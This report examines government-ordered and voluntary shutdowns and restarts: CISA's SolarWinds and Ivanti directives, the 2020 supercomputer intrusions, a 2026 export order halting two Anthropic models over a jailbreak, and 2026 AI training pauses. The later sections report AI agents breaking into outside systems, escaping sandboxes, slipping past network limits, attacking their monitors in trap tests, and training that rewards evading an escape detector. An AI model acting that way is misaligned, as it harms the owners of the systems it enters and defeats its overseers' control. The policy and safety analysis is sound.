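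Under these rules, a network meant all the machines that trusted Orion or shared login details with it, wherever they were. An agency that switched Orion back on also had to formally accept the remaining risk. CISA warned that the intruders had had long, secret access to SolarWinds' process for building the software, and might know the code well enough to find other flaws.

### What each restart step is for

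Before disconnecting Orion, agencies with the necessary skills had to preserve evidence by copying the memory or operating systems of the machines running it. Some traces of an intruder exist only in a computer's working memory and are lost when the power goes off, so CISA wanted disconnected machines left on if the agency could still copy them. Agencies without forensic staff had to disconnect Orion at once, which protected their networks sooner but made it harder to find out what the intruders had done.

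Rebuilding a system means reinstalling its operating system and other software from a trusted source. Deleting malicious files is less reliable because it removes only the ones investigators have found. Agencies also had to isolate their backups of the infected versions so that nobody would restore the backdoor by accident.

An intruder who has an administrator's password can still log in to a rebuilt machine, so agencies also have to replace passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves. Many systems give a user a temporary digital ticket or token after login, and whoever steals it can get in without the password. The Ivanti directive therefore required agencies to cancel tickets and tokens as well as reset passwords. It required two resets for some accounts, probably because some systems can accept the previous password for a while.

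The last step, checking connected systems, addresses the main technical difficulty, which is that an intruder removed from one machine may still have access through another. Suppose an intruder enters through machine A, steals an administrator's password and creates an ordinary-looking account on machine B. The agency rebuilds A, and every scan of it comes back clean. The intruder then logs in to B, waits for an administrator to use it, steals the new password and returns to A. No test of A alone could have revealed this, and a scan of both machines might also miss it because nothing on B looks malicious.

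The sequence of steps matters because an intruder who is still inside when an agency changes its passwords may capture the new ones. The SolarWinds order originally told agencies to remove all the intruders' accounts and hidden footholds first, then rebuild every machine that Orion monitored and reset the passwords. The January guidance replaced that blanket instruction with the conditions in the table, which relied more on each agency's forensic work.

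### The Ivanti order of 2024

Ivanti Connect Secure lets staff reach an internal network from outside, and Ivanti Policy Secure controls which users and devices can join the network. An intruder who controls either product can collect the passwords of people logging in.

On 19 January 2024, CISA (2024) told agencies to apply temporary protections, remove any device showing signs of intrusion and install Ivanti's updates within 48 hours of their release. But the updates were late, and Ivanti found another flaw that hackers were already exploiting, according to Duo's *CISA*, a report on a security company's news site. Some intruders had also bypassed the temporary protections and erased traces that Ivanti's checking tool might have detected.

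On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* ordered agencies to disconnect every copy of both products by 11.59 p.m. on Friday 2 February. It made no exception for important work. To bring a device back, an agency had to save the device's settings, reset it to its factory state, install a supported version of the software, restore the settings and replace the keys, certificates and passwords. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts associated with the products, and reset those accounts by 1 March.

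The devices had stayed connected for up to two weeks after the first directive. CISA's initial choice to allow this was defensible, because temporary protections existed for Ivanti's products and none had existed for Orion. But intruders could find a way around those protections, and a compromised device could pass Ivanti's check.

The restart conditions had a similar weakness. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2*, issued on 9 February and revised on 4 March, advises defenders to assume that a skilled intruder may have left a foothold that survives a factory reset and lies dormant indefinitely. Yet the procedure for returning a device to service still relied on a factory reset, so an agency could comply fully and still not be sure the device was safe. CISA warned that continuing to use the products carried significant risk, but did not ban them. Replacing the product would have removed the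 risk of a surviving foothold on it, but not the danger from passwords already stolen.

### Did agencies comply, and did the intruders leave?

Most of the public evidence on compliance concerns SolarWinds. A CISA official told GAO that most agencies with affected versions had completed the required steps. GAO also collected reports from 23 large civilian agencies. Eighteen said they had performed forensic analysis, and the rest gave no answer. Asked about suspicious activity on their networks, five agencies said they had seen some and 14 said they had not. The question did not apply to the other four, or they left it blank.

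The agencies made these reports themselves, and six told CISA that they lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept activity logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On 13 December, even 180 days of logs would have reached back only to mid-June, after the infected updates had stopped being available, so an agency with those logs could still have had no record of how the intrusion began.

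Removing the intruders took far longer than disconnecting Orion. In April 2021, CISA gave agencies with evidence of a deeper intrusion until noon on 16 July, seven months after the original order, to investigate its extent and take any removal steps their findings required. By August, four agencies had completed the investigation and had either finished the removal or planned to, with some departures from CISA's instructions. Another four had investigated and reported nothing that required further action.

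GAO concluded that this work had given some confidence that the intruders were gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access. It reported no confirmed case of access surviving the measures, though this is only modest reassurance because of the missing logs.

Less is known about the Ivanti order. On 9 February, a week after the deadline, CISA told any agency that had not yet disconnected the products to do so immediately, which suggests it thought some agencies might have missed the deadline. CISA promised to give senior officials a report by June 2024 on all agencies' progress, but no public version has appeared. There is no known public estimate of what either disconnection cost.

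### The supercomputers that went offline in May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into research supercomputers in several European countries. Like the clusters that train AI models, these machines consist of many linked processors, and researchers log in to them remotely. The computing centres took the machines offline on their own initiative, not under government orders, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised the British centres.

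The most prominent British case was ARCHER, the national academic supercomputer, run by the University of Edinburgh's computing centre, EPCC. Another site had warned ARCHER's manufacturer about an attack, and the manufacturer found traces of it on ARCHER. On 11 May, EPCC blocked logins but let running and queued jobs continue, SecurityWeek (2020) reported. It later took the whole service offline and reopened it on 21 May.

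According to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), EPCC prepared to reopen by resetting users' passwords and keys, changing administrators' credentials, restoring local files to their pre-intrusion state, scanning other storage, tightening security and adding monitoring. Users then needed both a password and a key to log in. Requests through the self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mainly because everybody needed new credentials.

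Other centres acted on less evidence or took longer to reopen. The operators of Isambard, a regional machine in south-west England, took it offline although they had found no sign of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). The German centres at Jülich and Dresden shut down machines, and the Swiss national centre closed outside access, ZDNet reported in *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. When ARCHER reopened, the Leibniz centre near Munich had cancelled all its users' passwords and keys but had not set a reopening date, according to Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*.

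The intruders exploited the way researchers log in. Many have accounts at several centres and use a private key, a file stored on their own computer. Anyone who copies the file can use it unless the researcher has protected it with a passphrase. RSE Sheffield's *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* (2020) says that this is believed to have happened in the European attacks. A centre cannot tell from its own records whether a user has protected the key, so an intruder could use a key stolen from a badly run machine to enter even a well-run one.

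### Reopening without knowing the flaw

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account of one centre's decisions. James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, took charge of the response at the University of Bath, whose machine, Balena, had about 400 users. The university had no incident plan for Balena. On 12 May he authorised a temporary stop to outgoing connections. The next day an administrator concluded that intruders had compromised the machine, and the team took it offline.

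On 20 May, Davenport's team still did not know which flaw had given the intruders full control. The team was struggling to install a newer operating system, which might not have fixed the flaw. They decided to update the old system instead, and Balena reopened on 22 May after nine days. Reopening was risky, though less so than it would have been for a government network, because Bath's policy kept sensitive data off the machine. If Balena had stayed closed until someone identified the flaw, it could have been closed permanently. Davenport wrote six years later that people outside the classified world still did not know how the attack had worked.

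He also had to decide how many passwords to reset. Balena used the same passwords as the rest of the university, so standard practice would have been to reset all 25,000 accounts. But the university's first online examinations were due to start on Monday 18 May, with no IT staff on campus. He limited the reset to people who had used Balena while it was under attack. This probably avoided much disruption, but he later admitted that his team had not been clear enough about which users were affected.

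Davenport was most critical of how slowly warnings had travelled. Jülich told the manufacturer's German branch, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER's operators. Universities without contacts at the larger centres fared worse than Bath. An authority like CISA has an advantage because it can warn every agency on the same night.

The amount of research lost is hard to establish. ARCHER has 118,080 processor cores, so ten idle days would have lost about 28 million core-hours (one core running for one hour). The real loss was smaller because some jobs continued after EPCC blocked logins. EPCC reported 80% utilisation for May, close to April's 83%. Ten idle days would have limited May's utilisation to 68%, so the reported figure must either exclude the downtime or include the jobs that kept running. Scientists were using ARCHER for research on the coronavirus pandemic, according to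 The Independent's *Supercomputer researching coronavirus taken offline after ‘security incident’*, but no public list of delayed projects has surfaced.

Some of the stricter login rules lasted. Queen Mary University of London's *SSH tutorial* says the university has required both a password and a key since the attacks. At the HPC-UK meeting, staff asked whether requiring a second credential was an overreaction that might "stymie research". The rule especially hinders automated programs that log in repeatedly to move data or start jobs, since nobody is there to type a password. But it also stops a thief from getting in with a stolen key alone.

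## The 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed an export control on the AI developer Anthropic, and two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went offline for all customers worldwide. Anthropic had released them three days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person gets access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
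| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help with a cyberattack. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. The company had first shared a Mythos model in April, warning that its ability to find such weaknesses made it too risky to distribute widely. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports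 that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was the first model of this class available to the general public.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence "until further notice" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Paris, a Canadian student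 in Boston and Anthropic employees on work visas.

The order's terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also come from other companies' software rather than from a person logging in to Anthropic's website. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly through a sales platform or a coding tool.

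Even a good nationality check would have allowed many violations. Suppose Fable 5 had ten million users in the United States, 5% of them were foreign persons, and a check identified 99% of those. It would still have missed 5,000 people, and each one's use could have breached the order. Anthropic had been threatened with criminal penalties, so it had good reason to switch the models off and negotiate.

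The order restricted access to two finished models. Its published wording did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company's other models remained available. The order could still have slowed research, because foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that barring them might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

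### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without publishing a rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Early accounts had to guess at the legal basis because the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two later analyses, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, agree that Lutnick cited two provisions:

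- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision is likely to cover ordinary use of an AI model. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most natural thing to control, because anyone who copies them has the model. But customers only send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

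BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though an expert can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from them.

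Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that some of the model's answers might themselves count as technology, for example if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack tool. That theory would support controlling dangerous answers, but it would support banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from users.

The order was also much broader geographically than the military-intelligence rule, which covers a defined list of countries. Mayer Brown accepted that there was a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services but found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person.

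No court ruled on these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Based on the published arguments, Commerce had a reasonable claim to control the weights but a weak one to control everyday use.

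### What the Amazon researchers found

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

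David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the order a reluctant last resort. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions reports that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

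Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. If these findings are right, removing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in the report.

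Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion. The comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, but the bypass might also have worked on much harder ones. A better test would have applied the bypass to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its published results cover only the vulnerabilities in the report.

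There is little independent evidence. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) reports that a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work rejected the word "jailbreak" for it and called it defensive research. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that several companies besides Amazon had found bypasses, but describes their exact severity as unresolved. It adds that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a bypass for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. That is compatible with Anthropic's claim to have strong safeguards, since the company had said openly that no developer could prevent every bypass.

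Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was asked at a House hearing in July whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that evaluation was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

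The Amazon report also does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would give a user, at most, abilities that Mythos 5's approved users already had by design. Stopping those users made sense only if the government had another concern, such as who they were or whether a foreign power could access the model. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which would be consistent with the second concern. But that report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

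### Lifting the order without published conditions

Lutnick's first letter set out how to apply for a licence, which would have been an exception to the halt. Nothing published from it explains what Anthropic had to do to end the halt itself. US officials later told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz. This gave Anthropic a goal without specific criteria for meeting it. The Japanese regulator's order against TEPCO was also vague, but it at least named the inspection category to which the plant had to return.

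On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the missing criteria for rescinding the requirement, how long the decision would take and who would make it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

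Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Co-founder Tom Brown led the talks for the company while Amodei kept a low profile, which reportedly reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline.

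The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, whereas Los Alamos had restarted its least hazardous work first. The sequence for the models was sensible because a model's danger depends on who uses it as well as what it can do, and officials can vet a hundred organisations much more easily than the public.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three Anthropic commitments that Lutnick gave as his reasons: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

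Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce announced a nationality check. The published remedy therefore addressed the safeguards and left foreign access, the legal subject of the order, as it had been on 9 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

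### The new classifier

The main technical change was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases might yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99% success rate is less reassuring if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors use and can detect repeated attempts. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how well the classifier would stop others.

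The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It did not publish the new false-alarm rate, but when misuse is rare, even a low rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests use the forbidden technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of them along with 1% of the harmless requests. It would then block almost 10,000 harmless requests, which would be about 99% of all the requests it blocked.

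CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This was the nearest thing to an independent check before the restart, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, this also weakens the case for the original order.

Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to assist the testers. It also promised to share information about serious bypasses quickly and to provide computing power for government research. These measures should help officials find problems before a model's public release, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model afterwards. But the measures built on nearly two years of cooperation, and government testers had already spent time on Fable 5 before its release.

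Anthropic could probably have made all these changes with Fable 5 still available, since a developer can add a classifier to a running service, so the halt was most useful as pressure. If Sacks was right that the company had refused to act on the report, that pressure produced a fix within weeks. A narrower order, giving Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique before losing access, might have achieved the same thing without disrupting its customers.

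### A scale for rating bypasses

The dispute arose partly because the government and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious a bypass is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (no real consequence) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

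An assessor scores the bypass on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level if the formula understates the danger, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. CNAS had proposed a similar test a few days earlier.

| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the bypass add to what an attacker can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
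| How many kinds of dangerous task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long automated tasks, or only in one exchange? | None | Depth |

Capability gain matters most on Anthropic's scale. If a bypass provides none, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops there, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability discovered in 2021. Tricking a model into finding it that December, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but doing so today would not help them because every scanner already detects it.

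On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score zero or close to it, since weaker models could do the same work. The government would presumably have scored it much higher. The scale would have clarified their disagreement but not resolved it, because someone still has to measure the capability gain. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported bypass and test it on models from across the industry. Their measurements would be more credible than those of the company whose product is at risk.

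Measuring against existing tools can also miss gradual increases in risk. If several developers release slightly more capable models in turn, a bypass of each may add little to what the previous one already offered, so every bypass scores low while attackers' abilities keep growing. The scale is useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but a government cannot use it to judge whether the whole industry has become too dangerous.

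Anthropic also opened a channel where anyone can report a bypass of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings and warn other developers, but criticises it for covering only cybersecurity. The channel does not pay contributors.

### Costs to customers and to Anthropic

No measured total of the order's cost is available, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published a figure for lost revenue. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before it became unavailable for nearly three weeks, so there were few normal sales to use as a baseline for estimating the loss.

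Legion LegalTech claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion was a litigant and had used the product for at most three days, and older Claude models remained available. But some customers had connected their software to Fable 5 immediately, and they had to find every tool that used it, switch to another model and check that the replacement met their contractual and regulatory requirements. Steptoe, another law firm, advised companies not to let anything critical depend on one model. It also warned that global firms might have to restrict employees' access to some tools based on citizenship.

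The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more for security. Its users were organisations looking for weaknesses in their own software, and without it those weaknesses could go unfixed for longer. Nobody seems to have estimated how many they would have found.

Anthropic risked more than lost sales. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove pointed out that the government's ability to switch off Anthropic's models at will could hurt the offering.

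### Experts, Congress and allies

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the order was hampering legitimate defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called its restriction on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd". An open letter led by the security specialist Alex Stamos argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders without a real risk to justify it. The argument is convincing for Mythos 5 but weaker for Fable 5, whose classifiers already blocked much security work.

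The order also had supporters outside the administration. According to Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with it and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if its concern was what such models can do. But the administration lifted the controls in under three weeks, after a technical fix and a set of commitments, which would be surprising if its main aim had been to damage the company.

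The main complaint in Congress was about procedure. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the order the formal review they give export licence applications, and said none was required. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

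By its terms, the order was meant to exclude foreign users, who had no part in the decision. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI.

### The effect on other developers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration had asked for the limit but not ordered it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what his company considered optimal.

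Under the government's formal policy, cooperation was still voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June export-control order may influence even companies that never receive one, because a request from officials is harder to refuse after a competitor has lost its best product overnight.

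No second order of this kind has become public. A court could still reject the legal theory if Commerce used it again, and some lawmakers want to give the government an explicit power instead. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that in July Ted Lieu, one of the four lawmakers who had questioned Lutnick, co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

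## What stopping and restarting AI training involves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. The companies chose to pause without a government order. The June order against Anthropic did not require a halt to training. When OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pauses are still useful evidence for governments of what it takes to stop and restart computing-intensive work.

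Most of the paused training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Earlier in training, a model mainly learns to predict text and takes no actions, but in RL it may write and run programs, use tools and search for information. An RL run can therefore damage other people's computers long before the model is released.

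| Pause | What stopped | Condition for restart | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Staff clear each job separately | Some jobs resumed quickly, others much later |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | That run | More evidence that safeguards worked and models behaved | Restarted 28 August |
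| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Network gap closed, further security tests | Resumed 1 October, except one model |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Outside tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | New security practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Higher-risk training tasks | New monitoring, manual review for some | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

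### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Gear Live (2026) reported that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs isolated software environments for its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each job to decide whether it could resume.

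During the two-week RL pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Work on customer products and other research continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Smaller training runs also continued while the largest was on hold, so that OpenAI could see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

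Astra complicated the restart because OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules, and so required its strictest security for all work with Astra. Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first (alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend), which was sensible because the results could help the company decide whether to resume the rest. But such work is not always low-risk, because testing whether a model will attack its surroundings requires giving it something to attack.

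Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days after that run restarted, gives some of the evidence the company had gathered. OpenAI researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July break-in and added traps to see whether a model would attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

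That is encouraging about Astra, but the delayed run was meant to produce future versions of it, and more RL can change a model's behavior. OpenAI later held back one such version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's two conditions for restarting: confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. These conditions were more specific than the August one because OpenAI knew which defect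 to fix.

An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, links the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on Friday 25 September, hours before it announced the pause. The disclosure may have influenced the pause's timing, but the restart conditions fit OpenAI's own explanation better.

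The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this was such an alert, the stop came about two hours late. A government that orders a halt would face the same problem, because the order takes effect only as fast as the company's staff and software can carry it out.

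RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, when OpenAI announced it and published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, which fits a count from 20 September, when the first run stopped. The wider pause began later, and lasted only six days if it started on the day OpenAI announced it.

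Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated spaces for running code), moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be separated from. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in common web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's second condition was worth having because closing the original gap would have met the first condition but left these other routes open.

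OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing" their activity from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect. In November the company said it was training frontier models without live internet access, so that restriction has outlasted the pause.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

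On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. The three incidents took place in an outside company's test environment, so many of Anthropic's restart conditions concerned its partners. Under the conditions listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators should normally run tests without internet access, check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it.

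The training pause applied to reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and a way of scoring the results. A training run can draw on many environments, so a developer can remove the risky ones and train on the rest. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still waiting for manual review and others for a better version of the new monitoring software.

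That software is a classifier that detects attempts to escape. In evaluations, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic had to modify it for training so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it. Suppose escaping helps the model complete a task, and the classifier catches nine attempts out of ten and scores each of those zero. The tenth still earns a high score, so training rewards whatever made it hard to detect. A developer therefore can't simply copy a safeguard from testing into training.

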